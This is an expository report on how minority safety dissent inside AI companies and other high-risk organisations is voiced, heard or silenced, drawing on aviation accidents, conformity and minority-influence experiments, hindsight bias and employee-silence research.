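# How minority safety dissent spreads or fades inside AI companies and other high-risk organisations

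## What safety dissent is and the steps a warning must pass

Safety dissent is open disagreement about danger inside an organisation whose work can do serious harm. For example, an engineer thinks a seal will fail in the cold, or a first officer thinks the aircraft is too low, but most of their colleagues, or their superiors, disagree. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied how a few people influence a larger group. Management researchers study why staff speak up or keep quiet, and safety scientists study accidents. Researchers in these fields share terms but don't always mean the same things by them, so this section defines the terms first.

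### Few in number, weak in power

De Dreu and Beersma (2001), in *Minority influence in organizations*, define minority dissent as publicly advocating and pursuing ideas, procedures or policies that challenge the position of the majority. Under this definition, a doubt that someone keeps private isn't dissent, and dissent doesn't have to be helpful or correct. This report defines dissent slightly more broadly, as open disagreement by one person or a few with what most of a group or its leaders believe or plan.

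The words "or its leaders" are there because the majority does not always have the power to decide. A safety department of two hundred people may be unable to delay a product that a chief executive could postpone alone, even if everyone else in the company disagreed. In a cockpit, too, a captain can overrule the rest of the crew. Before Kalitta 808 stalled and crashed in Cuba in 1993, both the flight engineer and the first officer called out the stall warning, but the captain, who had command of the aircraft, answered, "I got it, back off." *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) quotes the exchange as an example of open dismissal. According to *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), the crew had already ignored two remarks by the flight engineer about low airspeed.

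Dissenters can also benefit from defending the status quo. De Dreu and Beersma argue that people tend to favour existing arrangements because change takes effort, its results are uncertain, losses weigh more heavily than gains, and everyone knows more about the present state of affairs than about a proposed one. A minority that wants change is therefore both outnumbered and arguing against what people already favour, while a minority that resists change has that preference on its side. A safety doubt can defend the existing order, as in "The rule requires a clean test and we don't have one", or attack it, as in "our tests have been wrong for two years". De Dreu and Beersma's theory predicts that the first will get an easier hearing, but they did not measure this in safety disputes.

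### One engineer and her options

Suppose a pump passes a 500-hour endurance test with no recorded stoppage. An engineer notices that the logging software restarts whenever the pump stops, and she suspects that the software never recorded the stoppages.

An engineer who has a concern may say nothing. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, uses "silence" to mean withholding suggestions, concerns or information about problems from people higher up. An engineer who never looked at the log is also quiet, but she isn't silent in this sense because she has no concern to withhold. *Walking the Plank*, which describes a laboratory method for studying who speaks up about hazards, separates these two kinds of quiet. A recording can't show whether a quiet person is worried, so Noort and colleagues declined to label the quiet stretches of their cockpit transcripts as silence.

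Or she may tell the test lead without being asked, which is called voice. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, limits the term to informal, discretionary communication upwards, which excludes remarks that only reach peers. Here it covers speaking up to anyone inside the organisation, because a warning often passes between equals before it reaches a manager. Voice need not involve dissent. If the test lead thanks her and reruns the test, nobody has disagreed. She dissents if the others at the review meeting want to accept the result and she says that it shouldn't count.

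If she sends the logs to a regulator, she is whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger, as a member or former member of an organisation, to someone able to act on it. That person may also be inside the company, such as on a board committee, so whistleblowing and voice can overlap. Half of the 30 whistleblowers examined in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) made their first report internally.

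Finally, she may leave, which is called exit. She can combine these courses, for example by resigning and then writing to the regulator. If she resigns without explaining why, her colleagues learn only that she has gone.

### From noticing to remembering

Noort and colleagues describe a short chain of steps in a cockpit: a hazard raises a concern, someone voices it, someone listens, and the crew deals with the threat. This may take a minute, and the listener can usually act immediately. In a company, a warning must pass more steps, because the person who hears it often can't act immediately and the hazard may outlast everyone who knew about it.

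1. Someone notices. The engineer sees that the restarts don't fit a clean test.
2. She speaks, clearly enough for the listener to recognise a concern.
3. A listener credits the warning, which means treating it as plausible enough to need an answer or an action.
4. Colleagues repeat it. The test lead has no power to hold back the pump, so the point has to travel through him to people who do.
5. Someone with authority makes a decision on it.
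6. People who join later can still find it. The engineer has changed jobs, the test lead has retired, and the next pump is going onto the same rig with the same logging software.

A warning given as a hint may not get past the second step. Before Air New Zealand 901 flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, the first officer asked where the mountain was in relation to the aircraft. Pandolfo and colleagues interpret this as muted voice, a worry expressed as a question.

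A listener can credit a warning without agreeing with it. Pandolfo and colleagues count a reasoned refusal as good listening, alongside acting on the concern, asking about it and adding information. If a junior doctor proposes a wrong diagnosis, a senior doctor who says it is wrong and explains why has listened well. A reply given without taking in the concern does not count as good listening.

The transcript of Air Canada 759 shows that a crew can notice a problem, raise it and receive a sincere reply without the right decision following. In 2017 the crew lined up to land on a taxiway where other aircraft were standing. They saw lights that they thought were odd and asked the tower to confirm their clearance. The controller confirmed it and said that nobody else was on the runway, which was true but didn't help because the aircraft was heading for the taxiway. The crew accepted the answer.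 The controller ordered the aircraft to climb away only after a pilot on the ground called out on the open channel that it was on the taxiway.

The fifth step can also fail after everyone has understood the point. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with older disasters, describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, bond sales at a loss set off the run that destroyed the bank. The paper argues that permission to dissent is not enough, and that an organisation must agree beforehand which kinds of concern will be decisive, or its managers will reopen the argument each time.

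Cockpit evidence doesn't cover the sixth step. According to Pandolfo and colleagues, cockpit voice recorders keep only the last 30 minutes of sound, or two hours on modern aircraft, and the same crew is present throughout.

### Seventy per cent, five times over

Take the problems that somebody has noticed, and suppose that people voice 70% of them, that listeners credit 70% of those, and so on through repetition, decision and memory. Then

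0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

and about 17% of warnings survive all five steps. Out of a hundred, the count runs 70, 49, 34, 24, 17. Nobody in this story suppresses anything. At each step most warnings get through, and the losses come from ordinary things: a busy test lead, a list of forty open issues, a meeting that ran out of time. Making one step perfect lifts the total only to 24%. For an even chance of survival, every step has to work about 87% of the time.

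The 70% is illustrative, but research offers a rough figure for one step. Noort and colleagues estimate that people voiced roughly 44% of their safety concerns across earlier studies. If 44% of concerns pass the first step and 70% pass each of the other four, about 11% survive all five.

The steps aren't independent either. Multiplying the rates still works if 70% means the share of warnings reaching each step that pass it. But it can give the wrong answer if each rate is measured across all warnings and the averages are multiplied. Suppose half of all warnings arise in organisations where every step works 90% of the time, and half in organisations where every step works 50% of the time. The average at each step is still 70%, but 59% of warnings survive in the first group and 3% in the second. Overall, 31% survive, nearly double the earlier answer.

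Noort and colleagues found some dependence of this sort in recordings of real flights. Crews voiced fewer concerns on flights where earlier concerns had received a poor response, though the quality of listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation between flights.

### Which warnings leave a record

The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 are famous because Challenger broke up. If their managers had postponed the launch, there would be a record of the delay and perhaps of some complaints about the cost, and a mistaken warning leaves even less of a record.

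An invented example shows how much accident inquiries can mislead readers about warnings. Staff raise 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are wrong and 100 are right. Managers act in time on 70 of the 100 correct warnings. The other 30 end in accidents, and inquiries report on all 30. Someone who reads only the inquiries will find 30 correct warnings that managers neglected, and may conclude that managers never listen and that dissenters are never wrong.

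Much of the research lacks comparison cases. Noort and colleagues found that crews spoke up in all but two of 172 air accidents, which is strong evidence against the common idea that accidents happen because nobody says anything. (This doesn't contradict the 44% figure, since an accident counted if its transcript contained even one voiced hazard.) But the study can't show how often speaking up works, because it deliberately left out normal flights and close calls, where the successes would be. Beri and Baker drew their whistleblowers from lists of notable cases, and they acknowledge that a better sample would add reports that achieved nothing and wrongdoing that nobody reported. Kroll and colleagues write that the hazards behind famous disasters were well known beforehand. That may be true of each disaster, but to learn anything about causes, we would also need to know how many equally well-known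 hazards existed in organisations where nothing went wrong.

Pandolfo and colleagues partly address this problem. Of their 45 incidents, 15 involved deaths, 15 involved aircraft damage without deaths, and 15 involved neither. They also found warnings that were wrong. In 2001, for example, a Japanese controller told one aircraft to descend when they meant to address another, and the two nearly collided. But every incident in the sample included both a hazard and someone speaking up, so the sample excludes crews who stayed silent and false alarms on uneventful flights.

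A second difficulty is that readers of even a complete file know how each story ended. Fischhoff (2003) measured the effect of this knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975. He gave students a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and listed four possible outcomes. One group of 20 estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups of 20 made the same estimates after reading the passage with an added last sentence that stated one outcome as fact, a different one for each group.

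Students who did not read the last sentence put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. A false ending also raised estimates, with the probability of a Gurkha victory rising from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed that it had happened. In all 24 comparisons across this and three other stories, announcing an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

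His students also judged the evidence differently depending on the outcome they were given. They rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.28 with no outcome given, 5.78 after a British victory and 4.11 after a Gurkha one. The same effect can change how people see an engineer's memo about a seal. Once the shuttle has broken up, the memo looks like the most important document the manager had, and it is hard to see it as one of many on the desk.

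FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the finding. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a moderate hindsight bias (0.6 of a standard deviation), and two, from 2024 and 2025, did not replicate it. The original study had only 20 students in a group, so its percentages are rough estimates. Fischhoff grants that some revision after the event is reasonable, because an outcome can teach something about how likely it was. A disaster, for example, is evidence that the risk wasn't tiny. The error is failing to notice how far one's judgment has moved.

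A fair test of what happens to warnings would therefore start before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers would log every warning when someone raises it, with the stated danger, a rough probability and the reply, and would keep the warnings that proved mistaken. They would also ask staff privately about concerns they hadn't voiced, and have people who don't know the outcomes judge how good each warning was. Even then, if managers ground a shuttle because of a warning, there is often no way to find out whether it would have failed, although inspecting the suspect part sometimes settles the question.

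### What is different about AI companies

Such a test is harder in AI companies. They are young (OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021) and have few past accidents to learn from, whereas aviation has a century of them. An engineer who doubts a seal can chill it and see whether it still works. There is no comparable trial for the gravest harms people fear from AI, and informed people disagree about whether those harms are the right ones to focus on. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself because they think it draws attention away from how harm arises in systems already in use. They still see familiar preconditions of disaster in AI development, including permanent haste and a dislike of bad news. An employee who shares their view could dismiss a warning about a future model but take one about a current product very seriously.

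Money and belief also complicate safety dissent. Many employees hold shares that could make them rich, so arguing for a delay may cost them and their colleagues money. Their leaders often say they share the dissenters' fear. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A chief executive may therefore already agree with a dissenter that the technology could be catastrophic, and may give that as the reason a careful company should build it first. Their disagreement is then about a particular model and a particular test.

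## How one or two dissenters can move a majority

Whether colleagues believe a warning depends partly on how many people seem to share it. The laboratory research on this starts with experiments on how a unanimous group affects one person who can see that the group is wrong.

### Asch's lines and the value of one ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines. They had to say which of three lines on one card matched the single line on another. The two wrong lines differed from it by at least three quarters of an inch. The students answered aloud in turn. All but one were confederates of the experimenter, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The real participant sat near the end, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke.

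People doing this task without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8% of the critical trials. About a quarter never gave it, and some gave it nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some said they had decided that the others must be right. Others had suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but had gone along anyway.

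The participant sometimes conformed, but he was also a dissenter who told the truth more often than not. Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists* discusses Hodges and Geyer's reading, in which the typical participant dissents nine times and agrees three times. On that reading, researchers need to explain why people mostly disagree with the group but sometimes go along with it.

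When Asch varied the number of opponents, participants erred 3.6% of the time against one, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and participants erred 31.2% of the time against 15.

Breaking the majority's unanimity mattered much more. When one other person in the room gave the correct answer, participants erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. FORRT's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, puts the error rate with such a partner at 5%. Participants felt warmly towards the partner and said he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

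An ally helped even when he was wrong. When the majority picked a moderately wrong line and a lone confederate picked a worse one, participants' errors fell to 9%, close to the rate with a truthful partner. When the confederate was less wrong than the majority, errors fell by only about a third, and the participants who still erred mostly made his smaller mistake. So an ally with a bad answer can help someone give the right one, but an ally who takes a halfway position may draw people to it.

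An ally who changes sides can also weaken dissent. Asch had a partner answer correctly for six trials and then join the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 participants made no errors. Once the partner switched, errors immediately rose to about the level found with no partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, saying he had an appointment with the dean.

An engineer might think that her company's logging software failed to record a pump's stoppages during a test, while everyone else at the review meeting accepts the result. If one colleague also rejects it, Asch's results suggest that she will find it easier to keep objecting, even if his reason is a poor one, such as the colour of the oil. If he withdraws his objection halfway through the meeting, she may be no better off than if he had kept quiet. Applying an experiment about the lengths of lines to a review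 meeting is a large extrapolation. However, it is hard to attribute Asch's results to real uncertainty, because some participants still gave the majority's wrong answer when the lines differed by seven inches.

Support can help a dissenter hold out without persuading anybody else. The two dissenters on Kalitta 808 had each other's support, but the captain still overruled them.

### Blue slides called green

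Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, studied how minorities influence majorities. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed groups of six people a series of blue slides that varied only in brightness and asked them to name the colour aloud. Four were real participants, who had passed a colour-vision test in front of one another, and two were confederates. In some groups the confederates called every slide green, and in others they said green on two thirds of the trials and blue on the rest. tutor2u's *Minority Influence*, a set of teaching notes, gives the sample as 172 women.

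*Minority Influence*, a handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), reports how often participants answered "green" in this study and in its 1976 successor, Moscovici and Lage's *Studies in social influence III*. The 1976 study added groups where the confederates outnumbered the participants.

| Confederates and participants | Confederates consistent | Confederates inconsistent | Control group |
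|---|---|---|---|
| Two against four, 1969 | 8.42% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| Two against four, 1976 | 10.07% | 0.75% | 1.22% |
| Four against two, 1976 | 40.16% | 12.07% | 1.22% |

The two consistent confederates offered no argument and were plainly wrong, yet about one answer in 12 followed them. When they wavered, they had no detectable effect. Even the consistent pair's influence was small, and group size still mattered a great deal. In 1976, a consistent pair did slightly worse than a group of four who contradicted themselves. Consistency also made majorities more influential.

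Moscovici and his colleagues then tested participants individually on colours that ran from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent pair began to say "green" at a point where the control group still said "blue". The shift was larger among people who had never publicly agreed with the confederates. In the 1976 experiment, only the consistent minority produced this shift. Participants agreed with the majority of four in 40% of their answers during the session, but their answers on the later test did not shift.

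Dissenters can vary their answers and still be consistent if the answers follow a clear pattern. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki (1974; also described by Butera and colleagues) showed participants a mix of bright and dim blue slides. Some pairs of confederates always said "green", while others said "green" to one kind of slide and "green-blue" to the other. The pairs who varied their answers in this way won more agreement than the pairs who always said "green", and participants thought them more confident. Similarly, an engineer who objects to every test is only repeating herself, but if she objects to the runs where the software restarts and passes the rest, her colleagues can see the rule she is following.

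### Public agreement and private doubt

Moscovici explained these results with conversion theory. A person who disagrees with a majority wonders why he doesn't see what everyone else sees. He focuses more on the other people than on the slide, and may say "green" to end the disagreement. This agreement is compliance, and once he is alone he goes back to "blue" because he never re-examined the slide.

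When a minority disagrees, by contrast, people assume at first that it is wrong. If the minority persists and seems sure of itself, some people start checking the slide to find out what it could be seeing. They avoid agreeing openly, since that would make them deviants too, but their private view may shift. This shift, called conversion, may show up only later or on a related question.

Some evidence supports this account of where people direct their attention. Personnaz and Guillon (1985) studied discussions about abortion in which participants faced either one opponent or three. Afterwards, the participants listened to a recording and reported what they had thought at each point. As the discussion went on, negative thoughts turned increasingly to the content of the argument among those facing one opponent, and to the relationship among those facing three.

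Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence V*, used afterimages to test whether a minority could change what people saw, and not only what they said. Someone who stares at a blue slide and then looks at a white screen sees yellow-orange, and after a green slide they see red-purple. The researchers reasoned that if the minority changed how people saw the slide, their afterimages would change too. The participants didn't know how afterimages work, so they couldn't shift their answers to please anyone.

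Each participant sat with one confederate, who called a blue slide green. The experimenter told some participants that 81.8% of earlier viewers had also seen green (the majority condition), and told others that only 18.2% had (the minority condition). Hardly anyone said "green" in either condition. Participants then rated their afterimages on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple. In the second experiment, with 14 women in each condition, the average rating in the minority condition rose from 5.10 before the influence to 6.59 after the confederate had left the room. In the majority condition it fell from 5.06 to 4.71. The first experiment's results went in the same direction, but its groups started further apart, so the second gives clearer evidence. Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

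The finding didn't hold up. Doms and Van Avermaet, in the same journal in the same year, found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo found it only among participants who had become suspicious of the experiment. In the 1990s Robin Martin offered a simpler explanation. The original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it harder would see a redder afterimage. When he repeated the test with a purer blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way, whether the confederate was presented as part of a majority or a minority. Hearing someone call a blue slide green makes people look at it more closely, and the afterimages seem to have reflected only that closer attention.

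Moscovici and Personnaz had already answered Doms and Van Avermaet in a note, pointing out that the minority half of their own result had been confirmed and adding that "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality". A failed afterimage test doesn't refute conversion theory, but then the afterimages can't count in its favour either, and they were supposed to be its most direct evidence.

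A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues, which pooled the results of 97 experiments on minority influence, gives a better idea of how much of the theory is supported. Some experiments measured opinion in public and others in private. Some used direct measures, which covered the issue the minority had raised, while others used indirect measures, which covered a related issue. At the review meeting, a direct public measure would be a show of hands on whether to reject the pump test. An indirect private measure might be whether the test lead quietly asks for the raw logs on his next project.

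Minorities had more influence on private and indirect measures than on public and direct ones, as conversion theory predicts. The gap was wider when the minority belonged to a group that society regards as deviant than when it was just small. Looking back on the analysis in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) suggest that people agree less openly with minorities because they want to set themselves apart from them and align themselves with majorities. The theory also predicts that majorities produce only public compliance, but they changed private opinions as well.

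*Individual and group differences in minority influence*, a thesis from American University, found a similar division when the issue was students' part in decisions about tuition fees. It put participants in groups of six with either two or four confederates. The majority of four changed more attitudes immediately, but the pair had more effect on what participants did later.

Most of these experiments measured how people reacted on their own to a message or to a few strangers. In the review *Minority Influence*, Prislin (2022) notes that groups who must talk and reach a joint decision often behave differently, with members frequently changing their stated opinion on the issue the minority raised. A design review is more like one of these groups than a colour test, so dissent there may win more open agreement than the meta-analysis suggests. Prislin also concludes that minorities rarely prevail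 in either kind of study, and that when they succeed, it is mostly by making the majority question whether its own position is valid.

### Dissent that helps even when it is wrong

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that looking only for converts misses much of dissent's effect. In her account, a minority makes people think about the whole problem, which may lead them to an answer that neither side had proposed.

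Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) tested this with a puzzle. Participants saw a standard figure and six more complicated ones, and had to say which of the six contained it. Three did, one obviously and two less so. In each group of six people, either two or four confederates picked the obvious figure and a difficult one, which was sometimes wrong. Participants copied a majority of four more than they copied a pair. But with the pair, they found more correct figures that nobody else had named, even when the pair's difficult choice was wrong. Their new wrong answers did not increase, so they were not just guessing more freely.

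Nemeth's explanation is that facing a majority is stressful, and stress narrows people's attention to whatever the majority proposes. A minority is less threatening, so people can disagree with it and keep considering other options. In her later experiments, minorities also led people to recall more, use more strategies and look for information on all sides of an issue. People who had watched a consistent minority were more willing to disagree when they later faced a majority themselves, which fits what Asch found about allies.

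Letting the pump engineer finish can help even if she is wrong about the software, because a colleague who checks her claim may notice that a temperature sensor was never connected. However, the puzzle had answers that participants could find by looking longer, and it took little of their time. A team that investigates every mistaken objection may have no time left for the correct ones, and the experiments don't measure that effect. *minority influence theory* (2010), which reposts the abstract of a Berkeley working paper, claims more broadly that groups with dissenters make better decisions "on balance".

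Managers who want the benefits of dissent without the ill feeling it can cause often appoint a devil's advocate. This person's job is to argue against the plan, whatever they think of it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter did more to stimulate good thinking than people playing this role. One reason, suggested by conversion theory, may be that everyone knows the devil's advocate was assigned to object, so nobody needs to look at the evidence to explain the objection.

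A devil's advocate can still be useful. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment on the tendency to put more money into a losing course of action. The researchers formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed at the outset about where to invest, and appointed a devil's advocate in some of the groups. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate showed less of this tendency. The procedure may give people who already have doubts a chance to air them, but do little for a group that has none.

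How hard people work at playing devil's advocate may matter too. An interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, contrasts playing the part for ten minutes with spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about it. Someone who does the longer exercise may begin to see real problems, and the interviewee calls it close to a clone of authentic dissent.

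### Do consistent dissenters prevail?

Put together, Moscovici's ideas make an encouraging argument for anyone with an unpopular safety concern.

1. A dissenter who holds a steady position shows that she is committed to it.
2. Her colleagues can't easily explain the disagreement away, so they examine the thing she is talking about.
3. Having examined it, some of them privately come to agree with her.
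4. They say so, in sufficient numbers that the group or its leaders change course.

If all four statements were usually true, steady dissenters would usually win.

The blue-slide results support the idea that steadiness signals commitment, but people can also take steadiness for dogmatism. Gabriel Mugny gave people texts from minority groups, such as ecologists and antimilitarists, that held the same radical position in different styles. In one version the group was "absolutely" in favour of its position on every theme, and in the other it was "rather" in favour on some. Readers found the two versions equally consistent, but they openly agreed more often with the flexible one. The two were usually equally influential on indirect measures. When readers could attribute the rigidity to the members' psychology, the group had less influence, and a few studies found that readers moved away from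 a minority that seemed dogmatic.

A minority usually faces both the people who set the rules and a wider population that lives under them. Mugny therefore argued that it should stay uncompromising with the powerful, so that everyone can see that it offers an alternative, and be flexible with everyone else. The engineer might refuse to sign the test report but still agree with the test lead that 100 hours of rerunning would do instead of 500. However, the participants in Mugny's experiments were judging political texts, and none of them had to go on working with the people who wrote them.

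Colleagues can often explain the disagreement away, so the claim that they can't is weaker. In another study, Mugny used lines like Asch's and first showed some participants that the task involved optical illusions. Among those participants, the minority lost all influence, public and private, while the majority gained private influence, which it lacked among the other participants. The illusions gave participants a reason to think that one side was mistaken, and they assumed it was the minority. In a company, colleagues might explain the disagreement by saying that the engineer always worries, or that she doesn't understand the software.

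Self-interest affects whether people listen more closely to a minority or a majority. Martin and Hewstone (2003) found that people thought more carefully about a message from a minority when it argued for something that would not harm them personally, such as legalising voluntary euthanasia. When they expected the proposed outcome to hurt them, they paid closer attention to a majority. Listeners who hold shares or expect a bonus could lose money if a product is delayed, so a safety dissenter who proposes a delay may not get the extra attention that a minority's novelty would otherwise attract.

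It may also matter whether colleagues see the dissenter as one of them. David and Turner found that minorities won private, delayed agreement only when their audience saw them as part of its own group. Pérez and Mugny found that an outside minority could be more persuasive than an inside one if agreeing with the inside one was embarrassing. Butera and colleagues reconcile these results by supposing that people listen to their own dissenters until doing so threatens how they see themselves. If so, a warning from a separate safety team could be more or less persuasive than one from inside the product team, depending on how awkward it is for the product team to agree with one of its own.

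The third statement, that some colleagues come to agree privately, has the best support, since the 1994 meta-analysis found that pattern across many experiments. A related experiment suggests that dissent can make people less certain of their views even when it fails to persuade them. Tormala, DeSensi and Petty (2007) told students that either 86% or 14% of their fellow students supported a new university policy. Students agreed less when support was low. But those who felt they had resisted only because the policy had few supporters, and thought this a poor reason, became less certain of their own view and easier to persuade later. Majorities can also change private opinion. In four experiments by Diane Mackie (1987), students moved towards a position that they believed most others held, and the change was still there a week later. So even if the engineer raises private doubts about the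 pump, her colleagues' confidence may reduce those doubts.

The last statement has the least support. Moscovici and Personnaz ended their paper by asking how to get people to act openly on what they privately accept, and admitted that they had no answer. Laboratory participants who agreed with a minority risked some embarrassment in front of strangers, whereas a test lead who agrees with the engineer may have to explain a late delivery to the person who decides his promotion. Asch's participants gave in to the majority more than a third of the time, with much less at stake than the test lead has.

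Real dissenters also have advantages that laboratory ones lack. Moscovici's confederates called blue slides green, so they had no evidence to offer. Wood and colleagues note that researchers often define opinion minorities as people with no special competence or status, which excludes experts. An engineer who wrote the logging software and can show the restart times is in a much better position than the confederates were. So the small percentages from the colour experiments are a poor guide to her chances, and could be too low or too high.

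A dissenter may become less persuasive over time. Prislin and colleagues (2011) had people argue for their views in groups where most of the others were confederates, some of whom changed sides in certain conditions. People who won over their opponents argued more convincingly as the session went on, while those who met constant rejection argued less convincingly. An independent audience that read their written arguments noticed the decline. A dissenter who holds the same position for six months may argue it less well at the end than at the start, even if the evidence for it has become stronger.

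Few studies last long enough to test the claim that Moscovici's argument leads to. Prislin counted 238 empirical studies of minority influence published between 1960 and 2011 and another 33 up to the end of 2020, and most measured the effect of a single encounter. They support the more modest claim that a consistent dissenter does better than one who wavers, and probably changes more minds than she can see.

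She may not get the credit either. Majorities that adopt a minority's idea often forget where it came from, which psychologists call social cryptomnesia. A year after the review meeting, the test rig may have new logging software, and the test lead may believe that replacing the old software was his idea.

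## Why many doubts are never voiced

The dissenters in Moscovici's experiments always spoke because he had instructed them to. In a company, a potential first dissenter often keeps her concern to herself, and so does the colleague who might have supported her. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used the title phrase to describe employees widely withholding information about potential problems. They wanted to explain why a whole workforce can keep quiet about a problem many of its members have seen, which the shyness of a few individuals can't account for.

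### How managers and staff produce silence together

*Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of Morrison and Milliken's argument, starts with top managers, many of whom fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, because it threatens their sense of competence. Many also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Managers like these tend to make decisions centrally and seldom ask for opinions. When someone objects to a plan, they assume that she feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it.

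Staff watch how managers respond to concerns and discuss it with each other, and they may come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. This belief can be stronger than the facts justify. Suppose an engineer objects to a test result in March and misses a promotion in June. Her colleagues tell each other that she missed it because she objected, though it may have gone to someone better qualified. If managers ignore two or three suggestions about one policy, staff may conclude that managers ignore all suggestions.

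Managers hear few objections and assume that employees agree. Employees who feel shut out may also become less committed to the organisation, which seems to confirm managers' belief that employees only care about themselves. The silence can therefore continue without anyone ordering it, and neither side gets much evidence that its beliefs are wrong.

Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be more common where senior managers have worked together for a long time, where the organisation has many layers of management, and where managers differ from their staff in age, sex or ethnicity. They also expect employees who work closely together and stay for years to come more easily to a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous. Close colleagues can also convince one another that dissent is hopeless, even though Asch found that having one ally makes dissent much easier.

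Their account, in which managers' fear of feedback leads employees to keep quiet, is a theory, and the evidence they give for the whole chain is indirect. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. That suggests many workplaces discourage candour, but it doesn't show that managers' fear is the reason.

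### Fear and futility

People who stay silent in a meeting because they are afraid look the same as people who stay silent because they have given up, but the two problems need different remedies.

Suppose an engineer suspects that the logging software missed a pump's stoppages. She values a proper rerun of the test at 100 on an arbitrary scale, and thinks speaking up has a 30% chance of bringing one about. She also sees a 10% chance that it will damage her career, which she counts as a loss of 200. She speaks up because the expected gain of 30 exceeds the expected loss of 20. If she thought the chance of a rerun was only 10%, the expected gain would fall to 10 and she would keep quiet, even though she was no more afraid than before. She would also keep quiet if she still saw a 30% chance of a rerun but put the risk to her career at 20%, because the expected loss would rise to 40.

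An anonymous hotline might help employees who stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking up. It would do little for an employee who stays silent because she expects the company to ignore her. She would be more likely to change her mind after seeing a manager rerun a test because a junior colleague had asked for it.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about why they had kept quiet. The interviewees came from part-time MBA classes at a large city university and worked in consulting, financial services, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of the 40, 34 had felt unable, at least once, to raise something they thought was important with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking to those above them about problems, 23% clearly said they were not, and the rest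 said it depended on the person or the subject.

Twelve of the 40 interviewees feared being seen as a troublemaker, a complainer or something similar. Eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would make no difference, nine feared punishment, and eight worried about hurting or embarrassing someone else. Interviewees could give several reasons, and the order of these five means little because each was mentioned by only one more person than the next. Thirteen people also mentioned their inexperience or junior position, which could make speaking up seem riskier and less likely to work.

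Much of the fear was about colleagues. One woman at a consulting firm said she worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family". Milliken and colleagues suggest how a bad reputation might do lasting damage. Once people call someone difficult, they trust her less and include her in fewer discussions. She then finds it harder to get their help, which hurts her work and her chances of promotion. If that is right, speaking up also weakens her standing for the next warning, so she may decide to wait for a more serious problem.

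They compare the choice to an expected-utility calculation like the engineer's, but add that emotion can distort it. A frightened person more easily recalls things that went badly, so she may overestimate the danger. She may also have learned about the danger from other people's experiences. Several interviewees described colleagues whom a boss had humiliated or ostracised. Of the 34 interviewees, 26 believed that others knew about the same problem and felt just as unable to raise it.

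The study is more useful for understanding why people stay silent than for estimating how many do. The sample was small and fairly young, and its members had volunteered to talk about speaking up. They had mostly kept quiet about ordinary office matters. Fifteen people mentioned the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 14 the way the organisation worked, and 11 pay. An engineer might feel more obliged to speak up about a hazard that could kill someone than about matters like these.

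Later research has not settled whether fear or futility matters more. A review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology cites some evidence that apathy is more common than fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, which found that feeling powerless plays a key part. People with little power have reason to feel both fear and futility, because they can't make anyone act and can't protect themselves if a manager takes offence. A survey may therefore find both in the same people, which makes it hard to tell which one kept them quiet.

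### Unwritten rules about speaking

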